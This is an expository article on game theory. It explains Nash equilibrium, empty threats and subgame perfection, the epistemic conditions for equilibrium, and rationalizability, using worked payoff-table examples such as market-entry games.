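# Refinements of Nash Equilibrium and Moves That Cannot Be Anticipated

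## What is a Nash equilibrium, and how can it rest on an empty threat?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The mathematician John Nash introduced the concept in 1950, and economists use it to study markets, auctions, bargaining and other situations in which people act on guesses about one another. Many games have more than one Nash equilibrium. In some equilibria, a player holds back only because they fear a response that the other player would have no reason to give.

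Refinements of Nash equilibrium are stricter definitions meant to exclude such cases. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed subgame perfect equilibrium in 1965 and trembling-hand perfect equilibrium in 1975. Roger Myerson proposed proper equilibrium in 1978, and David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed sequential equilibrium in 1982. All four restrict what players can plan to do after a move that nobody was supposed to make, because Nash's definition puts almost no limits on those plans.

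### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game consists of players, a list of strategies for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how much each player values each possible result. When the result is uncertain, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

Theorists describe games in two ways. A game tree, or extensive form, shows the moves in order. Each branching point is a position where a player moves, each branch is an available action, and the payoffs are at the tips. If a player cannot tell certain positions apart because an earlier move was hidden, those positions form one information set, and the player must choose the same way at all of them. A payoff table, or normal form, leaves out the order of moves. For two players, it has a row for each strategy of one, a column for each strategy of the other,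 and a pair of payoffs in each cell.

A table can represent the same game as a tree because a strategy is a complete plan that specifies what a player does at every point where that player may have to move. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, traces the idea to the French mathematician Émile Borel, who in 1921 described a method of play as "a code that determines for every possible circumstance" what the person should do. John von Neumann used the idea to build a general model of games in 1928. A player loses nothing by choosing such a plan before play begins, since the plan can specify a response to anything the player might see during the game.

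*Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) gives a small example. Smith picks a disk size, Large or Small, and Jones sees the choice before picking a size too. Smith has two strategies and Jones has four, because each of Jones's strategies specifies a response to Large and a response to Small. One of those two responses always goes unused, but it still matters because Smith considers how Jones would respond to each size before choosing.

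Players may also randomise. A pure strategy is a single plan, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over plans. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) explains that a mixed strategy can be read as describing either a player who actually leaves the choice to chance or what the other players think this player will do.

A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff given that player's beliefs about what the others do. A player can sometimes compare two strategies without such beliefs. One strategy strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the others do. It weakly dominates the other if it never does worse and sometimes does better.

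### Nash's definition

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, needed only two pages for the definition. One combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in it is a best response to what the other players do in the other combination. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. In symbols, write sᵢ for player i's strategy, s₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else, and uᵢ for player i's expected payoff. The combination is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy tᵢ,

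uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

The inequality is weak, so a player may have other strategies that would do equally well. Empty threats get in through that allowance.

Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. Matching pennies shows why they are needed. Two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. In any pair of pure strategies, the loser would do better by switching, and the only equilibrium has both players choosing heads with probability one half. To prove the general result, Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, constructed a continuous rule that shifts each player's probabilities towards pure strategies that would give a higher payoff. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some combination of strategies unchanged, and at that combination no player can gain by switching.

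Van Damme sets out one argument for expecting players to reach a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a theory of rational play recommends a single strategy to each player, and the players know the theory. The recommended strategies must form a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise at least one player would have a reason to disobey. The argument assumes that the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Being a Nash equilibrium is therefore necessary for a good recommendation, but the argument doesn't show that it is sufficient.

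A Nash equilibrium cannot include a strictly dominated strategy, because the player would switch to the better one, but it can include a weakly dominated strategy. Nash had already given an example in which two players each have two strategies. Both receive 1 if both pick the first, and otherwise both receive 0. Both picking the second is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still receives 0. This equilibrium looks wrong because the first strategy never does worse for either player and sometimes does better. Nash listed the game as an example of "instability" but did not pursue the problem further.

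### A threat that nobody would carry out

The trouble is easier to see when the players move one after another. Suppose a firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant stays out, the game ends. If it enters, the incumbent sees this and either fights, for example by starting a price war, or accommodates the entrant. The table gives the entrant's payoff first.

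| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **In** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

(In, Accommodate) is a Nash equilibrium. The entrant gets 1 and would get 0 by staying out; the incumbent gets 1 and would get −1 by fighting.

(Out, Fight) is also a Nash equilibrium. If the incumbent would fight, the entrant gets −1 by entering and 0 by staying out, so it stays out. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans to do about entry, so it cannot gain by changing its plan. If the incumbent would instead fight with probability p, the entrant's expected payoff from entering is −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p. Staying out is then a best response whenever p is at least one half, and each such p gives an equilibrium in which the entrant stays out.

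But the threat behind them is empty, because once the entrant is in, the incumbent gets −1 from a price war and 1 otherwise. An entrant who thinks this through will therefore enter.

An empty threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium because the players' payoffs are expected payoffs, calculated at the start of the game. If the entrant is certain to stay out, the position after entry has probability zero, so a foolish plan for that position does not lower the incumbent's expected payoff. Such positions are off the path, meaning that play never reaches them if everyone follows the equilibrium. In most uses of probability, one can safely ignore an event that has no chance of happening, but van Damme (1990) points out in *Signaling and Forward Induction in a Market Entry Context* that this is not safe in a game, because the players' own choices determine the probabilities. Entry has probability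 zero here only because of what the incumbent would supposedly do after it. Myerson likewise notes that irrational behaviour after an event can be what keeps the event from happening.

Rasmusen recalls an old debate over whether a monopolist can keep rivals out by threatening a price war. Chicago economists such as John McGee, in 1958, objected that the war would hurt the monopolist more than sharing the market would. In Rasmusen's numerical version, the incumbent earns 300 alone, 50 if it shares the market and 0 if it fights. The entrant earns 40 if the incumbent shares, loses 10 in a fight and gets 0 by staying out. The incumbent has a reason to threaten a fight, since it earns 250 more if the entrant stays out, but once the entrant is in, fighting would lose the incumbent the 50 it could earn by sharing.

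Rasmusen notes that announcing a war would not deter the entrant, because the incumbent would still make the same choice after entry. But if the incumbent in the table above could first sign a binding contract to fight, the entrant would stay out and the incumbent would get 2 instead of 1. Signing the contract is then a move in the game, and Rasmusen advises including it in the tree. To instead accept every equilibrium that rests on a threat would amount to letting all players commit themselves to anything.

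### Subgame perfection

Selten's remedy was to test a set of strategies on each part of the game tree that is itself a game. Such a part, called a subgame, starts at a single position that the player to move can identify, contains everything that can follow, and does not cut through any information set. The whole game is a subgame of itself, and the smaller ones are called proper subgames. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches.

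The simple entry game has one proper subgame, which starts after the incumbent sees the entrant come in. Only the incumbent moves there, and its one best choice is Accommodate. Subgame perfection therefore rules out (Out, Fight) and every other equilibrium in which the incumbent would fight with positive probability, leaving only (In, Accommodate). Backward induction gives the same answer. It solves the last move, replaces the position where that move occurs with the resulting payoffs, and works back to the start. This procedure suits games in which everyone sees every earlier move, while subgame perfection also covers games with some hidden moves. Van Damme notes that every finite game has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium.

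The problem can arise even when the players' interests don't conflict. In the game of disk sizes, Smith and Jones both do better if they choose the same size, and best of all if both choose Large. Rasmusen finds three Nash equilibria in pure strategies. In one, Jones plans to choose Small whatever Smith does, so Smith chooses Small. Jones has no wish to harm Smith, but the plan works like a threat and leaves both worse off. In another, Jones plans to choose Large whatever Smith does. Both players then get their best result, although Jones's plan to choose Large even if Smith picks Small is just as senseless. Subgame perfection excludes both equilibria and keeps only the third, in which Jones would match either choice.

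By 1990, according to van Damme, game theorists agreed almost unanimously that Nash equilibria that fail this test make no sense. He is more cautious about backward induction in a later survey, which lists many of its critics. They object to its use in longer games, where a player has to keep expecting rational moves from someone who has just made an irrational one. That difficulty does not arise in the simple entry game, because entering is not irrational and the incumbent only has to compare two of its own payoffs.

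### The two-route entry game

The test stops working after a small change to the story. In the two-route entry game, an example constructed for this text, the entrant can stay out or come in by either of two routes. The incumbent sees whether the entrant has come in, but not by which route, and then chooses Fight or Accommodate. The entrant's payoff is again listed first.

| | Fight | Accommodate |
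|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Route 1** | −2, 0 | 4, −1 |
| **Route 2** | −1, −1 | 6, 1 |

For the entrant, Route 2 strictly dominates Route 1 because it yields −1 rather than −2 if the incumbent fights, and 6 rather than 4 if the incumbent accommodates. The incumbent's better response depends on the route. It prefers to fight after Route 1 (0 rather than −1) and accommodate after Route 2 (1 rather than −1).

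(Route 2, Accommodate) is a Nash equilibrium. The entrant gets 6, more than it could get by taking Route 1 or staying out, and the incumbent gets 1, while fighting would give it −1. (Out, Fight) is also a Nash equilibrium. The entrant would get −2 or −1 if it entered and the incumbent fought, so it prefers to stay out and get 0. The incumbent gets 2 when the entrant stays out, whether it plans to fight or accommodate, so it can't gain by changing its plan. If the incumbent would fight with probability f, the entrant's expected payoff from Route 2 is −f + 6(1 − f) = 6 − 7f, so the entrant is willing to stay out as long as f is at least 6/7.

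Subgame perfection cannot separate the two. The incumbent's information set contains two positions, one for each route, and a subgame must start at a single position and cannot split an information set. The only subgame is therefore the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

The threat to fight still looks suspect, because fighting makes sense only against Route 1, and an entrant has no reason ever to take Route 1. But if the incumbent has to move in (Out, Fight), the entrant has already done something the equilibrium ruled out, so it is no longer obvious what the incumbent should conclude about the route. The probability of Route 1 given entry is undefined, because it is the probability of Route 1 divided by the probability of entry, and both are zero. The same division by zero arises in Rasmusen (2006), *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, in an entry game where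 the incumbent does not know whether the entrant is strong or weak. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, addressed this problem by making players' beliefs at such points part of the solution.

The way the test fails is also somewhat arbitrary. Suppose the entrant decides in two steps, first whether to come in and then by which route, and the incumbent learns of the entry but not the route. The available courses of action and the payoffs are unchanged, but a proper subgame now begins right after the decision to enter. In that subgame, Route 2 strictly dominates Route 1, so the only equilibrium is (Route 2, Accommodate). The entrant therefore expects a payoff of 6 and comes in, so redrawing the tree has eliminated (Out, Fight). Van Damme uses a similar pair of games to show that subgame perfection can give different answers for two descriptions of what seems to be one situation.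 If the difference between the descriptions is inessential, an equilibrium that fails under one should not count as reasonable under the other.

In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten wrote that his earlier definition had not removed every difficulty about unreached parts of a game. He called his use of the word "perfect" premature and renamed the old concept "subgame perfect". His new concept relies on trembles, which are small probabilities of moves that nobody intended. Like the other refinements, it narrows the set of Nash equilibria. Rationalizability, which Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced in 1984, is instead broader than Nash equilibrium. Under it, players are rational and expect one another to be rational, but they can be wrong about what the others will do.

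In (Out, Fight), the incumbent assigns entry probability zero, but its picture of the game includes both routes and its strategy specifies a response to them. Entry would be an unexpected move. An unforeseen move is one missing from the picture, such as a third route the incumbent had never thought of. Borel's code for every possible circumstance does not cover it, because a planner can provide only for circumstances the planner has listed. The classical refinements deal with unexpected moves. To deal with unforeseen ones, theorists later devised games with unawareness, in which a player's picture of the game may be incomplete.

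## What must players know for their choices to form an equilibrium?

In the equilibrium (Out, Fight) of the two-route entry game, each firm is right about what the other plans to do, but Nash's definition does not explain how the firms came to be right. Epistemic game theory studies what players must know or believe about the game and each other for their choices to form an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) dates the field to the 1980s and describes it as a response to the refinements of Nash equilibrium. Those refinements often relied on intuitive judgments about rational play, which the new field tried to state formally.

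### Mutual and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who all arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late. This fact is mutual knowledge, but each student may think nobody else knows it. Once one of them says it aloud, they all know that the others know too, and the fact becomes common knowledge.

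The difference can change what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also retells a puzzle about diners with barbecue sauce on their faces. Suppose two diners are both messy, and each can see the other's face but not their own. Each already knows that at least one face is messy. The cook now announces this fact and says that a bell will ring until every messy diner has wiped their face. Nobody wipes at the first ring. Each diner then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce and wiped at once, so both wipe at the second ring. Both diners already knew what the cook told them, but the public announcement made it common knowledge.

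In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) prove three results that require less of the players than game theorists once thought necessary. Game theorists used to think that Nash equilibrium, too, depended on common knowledge. This was a natural idea, because if I play my part because you play yours, and you play yours because I play mine, the reasoning seems to go on forever. Kreps and Wilson wrote in 1982 that Nash equilibrium "supposes that strategies are 'common knowledge'" among the players. Aumann and Brandenburger list more than a dozen works that connect the two ideas, and add two of their own.

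### Knowing what the others will do

In these results, a player is rational if their choice maximises their expected payoff given their beliefs, and a player "knows" something if they give it probability one. Aumann and Brandenburger begin by observing that if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, then the choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows from the definition, because each choice is a best response to what the others actually do. Players don't have to know that anyone else is rational, or what anyone else knows.

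Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate this with a coordination game. Rowena picks C or D, and Colin picks c or d. Each gets 2 from (C, c), 1 from (D, d) and 0 otherwise, so (C, c) and (D, d) are both Nash equilibria. To describe what the players believe, Aumann and Brandenburger give each of them three possible types. A type specifies what the player does and what the player believes about the other's type. Rowena's type C₁ picks C, while D₁ and D₂ both pick D. Colin's types c₁, d₁ and d₂ follow the same pattern. Each player knows their own type, and the table shows how likely each pair of types was before the players learned their own.

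| | c₁ | d₁ | d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C₁** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| **D₁** | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| **D₂** | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Suppose the actual types are D₂ and d₂. From her row, Rowena gives probability one half to each of d₁ and d₂. Both of those types pick d, so she knows that Colin will pick d, and her best response is D. In the same way, Colin knows that Rowena will pick D. Both players are rational, each knows the other's choice, and they play the equilibrium (D, d).

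But Rowena does not know that Colin is rational, because she thinks there is an even chance that he is type d₁. That type gives probability one half to C₁ and one half to D₂, so c is worth 1 to him and d only 1/2, yet he picks d. Colin has the same doubt about Rowena, because D₁ makes the corresponding mistake. Rowena also does not know that Colin knows her choice, since d₁ would be unsure of it. The players are therefore in equilibrium even though their rationality is not mutual knowledge, let alone common knowledge.

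In an equilibrium, the players have correct beliefs about each other's choices. Suppose instead that Rowena is certain Colin will pick d, while Colin is certain Rowena will pick C. Rowena then picks D, Colin picks c, and both get 0. Each choice is a best response to a false belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for a Nash equilibrium. On its own, it implies only that the players' choices are rationalizable, which is a broader concept.

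### Mixed strategies as beliefs

Players rarely know exactly what the others will do, and in the equilibrium of matching pennies they cannot know. Aumann and Brandenburger assume that each player still picks a definite action, and they interpret a player's mixed strategy as the other players' beliefs about that action. A player's conjecture is their probability distribution over the other players' actions.

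One source of this reading is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, each player's payoffs vary slightly with a mood that only that player knows. A player in a given mood has a definite best action, but the others can only assign probabilities to that action. As the variations in payoffs shrink, these probabilities approach those of the mixed equilibrium. The reading also makes sense of the two-route entry game. For the entrant to stay out, it only has to be at least 6/7 sure that the incumbent has decided to fight. The incumbent doesn't have to leave that decision to chance.

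Aumann and Brandenburger's Theorem A applies to two players. If the players' payoffs, rationality and conjectures are all mutual knowledge, then their conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof uses φ for Rowena's conjecture about Colin and ψ for Colin's conjecture about Rowena. Colin knows Rowena's payoffs, that her conjecture is φ and that she is rational. If an action were not a best response to φ, he would know that she would not choose it and would give it probability zero. So every action that ψ gives positive probability is a best response to φ. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, every action that φ gives positive probability is a best response to ψ. A mixture of best responses is itself a best response, so (ψ, φ) is a Nash equilibrium.

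Tan and Werlang proved a similar result in 1988, but they assumed common knowledge of the payoffs, the conjectures and the players' rationality. Theorem A requires only mutual knowledge of these. Aumann and Brandenburger note that the players must know each other to be rational as well as being rational themselves, because otherwise Colin's conjecture could give weight to foolish actions that Rowena would never take.

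The theorem is about what players believe, and their actions may still fail to match. The coordination game has a third equilibrium, in which Rowena picks C with probability 1/3 and Colin picks c with probability 1/3. If the players hold these conjectures, each expects a payoff of 2/3 from either action, so either choice is rational. Rowena may then pick C while Colin picks d, and both get nothing. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, therefore describe Nash equilibrium as a property of beliefs rather than of play. This makes it less useful for predicting play than it looks, at least when the equilibrium is mixed.

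### Why three players need more

With three players, each player's conjecture is about the combined actions of the other two. Rowena and Colin may disagree about what the third player, Matt, will do, and then no single mixed strategy represents their beliefs about him. Even if all the players agree about each individual, one of them may think that the other two players' actions are correlated, whereas mixed strategies in a Nash equilibrium are independent.

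Aumann and Brandenburger use a three-player game to show the problem that correlation creates. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies, and Matt chooses between two bets that do not affect their payoffs. Bet W pays him 3 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. Bet E pays him 2 either way. In the only Nash equilibrium, the coins match half the time, so W pays 3/2 on average and Matt picks E.

Now suppose Matt has private information that leads him to give probability 3/8 to two heads, 3/8 to two tails and 1/8 to each of the two mismatches. He still thinks each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, as Rowena and Colin do, but he thinks the coins will match with probability 3/4, which makes W worth 9/4. He rationally picks W, and the other two expect him to. The players agree about what each person will do, yet their conjectures are not a Nash equilibrium, because W is not a best response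 to two independent fair coins.

In this example, everyone's rationality is common knowledge and the full conjectures are mutual knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger can extend it so that everyone knows the conjectures, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on for any finite number of steps. Equilibrium still fails, so no finite level of mutual knowledge of the conjectures is enough to guarantee it.

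Their Theorem B adds two conditions. The first is a common prior, which means that the players' probabilities differ only because their information does, as Rowena's and Colin's do in the table of types. The second is that the conjectures are common knowledge. If payoffs and rationality are also mutual knowledge, then any two players hold the same conjecture about a third, and the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

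The proof uses only the situations in which the conjectures are common knowledge. In all of them, Matt has the same conjecture about Rowena and Colin, whichever bet he picks. Under the common prior, an observer who learned his bet would therefore learn nothing about the two coins. The same holds for each of the other players, so all their actions are independent. Everyone's conjecture about Rowena must also match the prior probabilities of her actions, so they cannot disagree about her. The rest of the proof works like that of Theorem A.

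The common prior is essential to this argument. Without it, Matt could believe that the coins tend to match while Rowena and Colin believed that they were independent, and this could all be common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger mention the alternative of assuming outright that conjectures are independent and that players agree about one another, but they find independence doubtful as a starting assumption.

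### Where would such knowledge come from?

All these conditions are sufficient, but none is necessary. Aumann and Brandenburger note that players can "blunder into" an equilibrium without knowing much about anything. They also show that for any Nash equilibrium, there is a possible situation in which the conditions hold.

The conditions therefore do not separate sensible equilibria from senseless ones. In the two-route entry game, suppose it is common knowledge that the entrant will stay out, that the incumbent plans to fight, what the payoffs are and that both players are rational. These assumptions are consistent, because the incumbent is certain that entry will not happen, which makes planning to fight rational by the definition used here. More knowledge of this kind would not lead the players to abandon the empty threat. To exclude it, a theory needs an assumption about what the incumbent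 would do, or believe, if entry happened after all.

A separate worry is that knowing what another person believes is already a lot to ask. Aumann and Brandenburger answer with the example of a woman buying a car. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows those statistics, so she knows his conjecture about her. The example is plausible, but it covers only half of what Theorem A requires, since the salesman would also have to know her conjecture about him. Aumann and Brandenburger themselves say they don't want to make too much of the example.

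The common prior raises a similar difficulty. Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, notes that nobody knows how players would arrive at one before the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a broader objection, which Tan and Werlang were among the first to raise. If players choose simultaneously, it is odd to assume that they have correct beliefs about one another's choices. A shared history or culture might supply such beliefs, as when drivers know which side of the road others will use. Dekel and Siniscalchi conclude that strategic reasoning alone cannot produce equilibrium behaviour, and suggest that theories of learning may justify it better. That seems right for the coordination game above, where Rowena cannot be certain from the payoffs which equilibrium Colin has in mind.

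Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions also involve more common knowledge than they first appear to. Polak (1997), in *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality*, showed that they imply common knowledge of rationality in games of complete information, where the payoffs are common knowledge. Under Theorem B, rationality is mutual knowledge, so the conjectures give positive probability only to best responses. If payoffs and conjectures are common knowledge, everyone can work this out, everyone knows that everyone can, and so on, which makes it common knowledge that each player will choose a best response. The argument depends on common knowledge of the conjectures, so it does not carry over to two players who have only the mutual knowledge that Theorem A requires. But many applications treat payoffs as common knowledge, and anyone who uses Theorem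 B in them for three or more players is also accepting common knowledge of rationality.

### One list of actions for everyone

Aumann wrote in 1987 that a model must be common knowledge among the players, or the analysis would be incoherent. He and Brandenburger withdrew that view in 1995. They came to see their system of types as a language for describing what players believe, and concluded that no fact about the real world has to be common knowledge.

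Their model still starts with a set of players and a fixed list of actions for each. Types can differ in their payoffs, beliefs and choices, but the lists are the same for every type, and every conjecture is a probability distribution over the listed actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard results in the field all assume the available actions are common knowledge.

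A player's doubts about whether an action is available can still fit into such a model. In the late 1960s, Harsanyi argued that uncertainty about any part of a game's structure can be turned into uncertainty about payoffs. If the incumbent is unsure whether Route 1 is open, for example, the model can include Route 1 and allow that taking it might be ruinously expensive. This works because the incumbent has Route 1 in mind. If it has never thought of a third route, its conjecture assigns that route no probability, not even zero. To describe such an incumbent, theorists have to let the players' lists differ, as in games with unawareness.

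## What follows from rationality alone?

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently showed that common knowledge of rationality guarantees only that players choose rationalizable strategies. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the other players will do, every strategy that belief treats as possible is a best response to some belief of the same kind, and so on without end. These beliefs can be wrong, so the players' strategies need not form a Nash equilibrium.

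Bernheim thought that correct forecasts were too much to expect from players who choose once, without seeing one another's choices. Economists often expect an equilibrium because some process, such as a changing price, moves a market towards it. A single play of a game has no such process, and players who knowingly repeat the game are playing a new, larger one. A shared culture can help, but players may not have one. Bernheim borrows an example from Thomas Schelling, in which two people have to meet in New York without agreeing on a place beforehand. Natives go to Grand Central Station and tourists go to the Empire State Building. If a native has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habit, neither has an obvious place to go.

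### Finding the rationalizable strategies

Suppose B contains some of each player's strategies. Let Λ(B) contain every strategy that is a best response to some belief about the other players, where the belief gives positive probability only to their strategies in B. The rationalizable strategies form the largest set for which

B = Λ(B).

Every strategy in such a set has a justification within the set, and the set includes everything that can be justified in this way. The definition specifies the largest set because smaller ones may satisfy the equation too. In Rowena and Colin's coordination game, C and c satisfy it by themselves, and so do D and d, but the largest set contains all four strategies. Van Damme argues that if a theory of rational play recommends a set of strategies to each player and gives nobody a reason to disobey, all its recommendations must be rationalizable.

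In a finite game, one can find the set by elimination. The first round deletes every strategy that is not a best response to any belief. Each later round repeats the test, allowing only beliefs about the strategies that remain, until there is nothing left to delete. At least one strategy per player always survives. The following game, based on an example of Bernheim's, takes two rounds. Rowena chooses the row, and her payoff comes first.

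| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | b₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **a₂** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **a₃** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 | 0, 1 |
| **a₄** | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 | 10, −1 |

Colin gets 1 from b₄ against Rowena's first three strategies and −1 against a₄. If he picked b₁ or b₃ with equal probability, he would expect 3.5, 2, 3.5 and 0 against her four strategies, which is more than b₄ gives him in every case. So b₄ is eliminated in the first round. Rowena's a₄ survives that round because it is her best response to b₄. Once b₄ is eliminated, a₂ gives her a higher payoff than a₄ against each of Colin's remaining strategies, so a₄ is eliminated in the second round.

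The other six strategies survive. Rowena would play a₁ if she expected b₃, and Colin would play b₃ if he expected a₃. Rowena would play a₃ if she expected b₁, and Colin would play b₁ if he expected a₁. These beliefs form a cycle that justifies all four strategies. The remaining two, a₂ and b₂, are best responses to each other and form the only Nash equilibrium. Bernheim points out that if both players avoid the equilibrium strategies and are equally good at outguessing each other, each gets 3.5 on average, compared with 3 in the equilibrium.

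Each round of elimination requires one more level of knowledge. Colin only has to be rational to avoid b₄, but Rowena must also know that he is rational to rule out a₄. In *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, Tan and Werlang (1988) proved this for any number of rounds. They also proved the converse, that every strategy surviving all the rounds is a best response to some beliefs consistent with common knowledge of rationality, so rationality alone cannot rule out any more strategies.

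### Strict dominance and correlated beliefs

With two players, this procedure is the same as repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies, as long as a strategy can also be dominated by a mixed strategy. A strictly dominated strategy is clearly never a best response. The converse is less obvious, because the better alternative may depend on what the player believes the opponent will do. For example, b₁ gives Colin more than b₄ against a₁, but against a₃ only b₂ or b₃ does.

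John von Neumann's minimax theorem fills the gap. Let s be a strategy that is never a best response, σ a possible replacement, μ a belief about the others, and u the player's expected payoff. Then

min over μ of max over σ [u(σ, μ) − u(s, μ)] = max over σ of min over μ [u(σ, μ) − u(s, μ)].

The left side is the smallest gain, across all beliefs, from replacing s with a best response to the belief. It is positive because s is never a best response. The right side is therefore also positive, so a single mixed strategy does better than s under every belief.

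The theorem applies only if every average of two permitted beliefs is also permitted. That is always true with one opponent. With two opponents, it is true if the player may think that their choices are correlated, but not if the player must treat them as independent. For example, someone might be certain that two coins both show heads, or certain that both show tails. Either belief is consistent with independent coins. But their equal average gives each coin an even chance of heads while making it certain that they match, so it does not treat the coins as independent.

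*Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) gives a three-player game in which this matters. One player picks U or D, another picks L or R, and the third picks A, B or C. The table shows the third player's payoffs.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U and L** | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| **U and R** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **D and L** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **D and R** | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

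If the third player expects the other two to play either U and L or D and R, each with probability 0.5, B is worth 0.7 while A and C are each worth 0.5. But B is never a best response if the third player must treat the other two choices as independent. Let p be the probability of U. Whatever the probability of L, the chance that B pays off is at most the larger of p and 1 − p. A pays 1 with probability p and C pays 1 with probability 1 − p, so one of them must be better than B.

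The other two players would choose D or R only if they thought the third might choose B. If players must believe that their opponents choose independently, B is eliminated first, then D and R, leaving only U, L and A. If correlated beliefs are allowed, every strategy survives.

Bernheim required independent beliefs. He argued that players who choose separately cannot affect each other, so correlation makes no sense, and that any communication between them belongs in the game itself. Aumann disagreed. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) treats a player's choice as the result of information, which may also bear on what others will do. In an account of the dispute quoted in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996), Bernheim attributes to Aumann, among other arguments, the claim that two players who went to the same school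 may be inclined to act alike. Bernheim replied in 1986 that the school could matter only if it taught them something beyond the game, and that this influence would not come from rationality.

Hillas and Kohlberg answer that a player can hold correlated beliefs about the others even if they choose independently and share nothing except their rationality. In their example, two players can coordinate on an efficient result worth 9 to each or a safer one worth 8. A player who alone chooses the safe action gets 7, and one who alone chooses the other action gets nothing. A third player bets on which result they will reach, without knowing whether rational people in general tend to play safe. If the third player saw one player's choice, he would learn something about people in general, and so about the other player. Hillas and Kohlberg argue that requiring independent beliefs means requiring players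 to be certain about matters on which the theory is supposed to let them be wrong.

This reply is strong because it doesn't depend on hidden communication. Brandenburger and Dekel suggest that independence suits a laboratory where the players sit in separate rooms, but the third player could have the same doubts there. Tan and Werlang treat independence as an extra assumption. Common knowledge of rationality alone implies only the correlated version, which is the same as repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies.

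### Wrong forecasts in the two-route entry game

In the two-route entry game, the first round eliminates Route 1 because Route 2 strictly dominates it. The other four strategies survive because Out and Fight are best responses to each other, as in the equilibrium (Out, Fight), and so are Route 2 and Accommodate.

The empty threat therefore survives too, along with two results that are not Nash equilibria. If the entrant expects a fight while the incumbent plans to accommodate, the entrant stays out unnecessarily. If the entrant expects accommodation while the incumbent is certain that nobody will enter, the entrant takes Route 2, the incumbent carries out its plan to fight, and each gets −1. Both firms chose best responses to their beliefs, yet the incumbent faced a move it did not expect. Such a move may result from a wrong forecast here, whereas in a Nash equilibrium it can only be a departure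 from what the players were supposed to do. The payoff table does not show how the incumbent might reconsider after seeing the entry, which is one reason Pearce also developed rationalizability for game trees.

Because rationalizability allows wrong forecasts, it often predicts very little. It rules out no strategies in matching pennies or the coordination game, and Bernheim himself called the number of rationalizable strategies a severe problem for prediction. Aumann gives an example of what can happen when players' probabilities need not agree. In this game, the column player loses whatever the row player wins, and the table shows the row player's payoffs.

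| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Top guarantees the row player at least 1, and Left guarantees that the column player loses no more than 1. Rational players need not choose these strategies, because each may be confident of outguessing the other. A row player who believes the column player will choose Centre with probability 2/3 and Right with probability 1/3 expects 3 from Middle, and the column player can have equally hopeful beliefs. Both then expect to win 3, even though their winnings must add up to zero. All six strategies are rationalizable.

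Rationalizability does not require an explanation of how the players came to predict one another correctly. When each player has only one rationalizable strategy, the prediction is much better supported than an ordinary equilibrium. Van Damme describes a class of games in which each player wants to do more when the others do more. If such a game has only one equilibrium, the strategies in that equilibrium are the only rationalizable ones.

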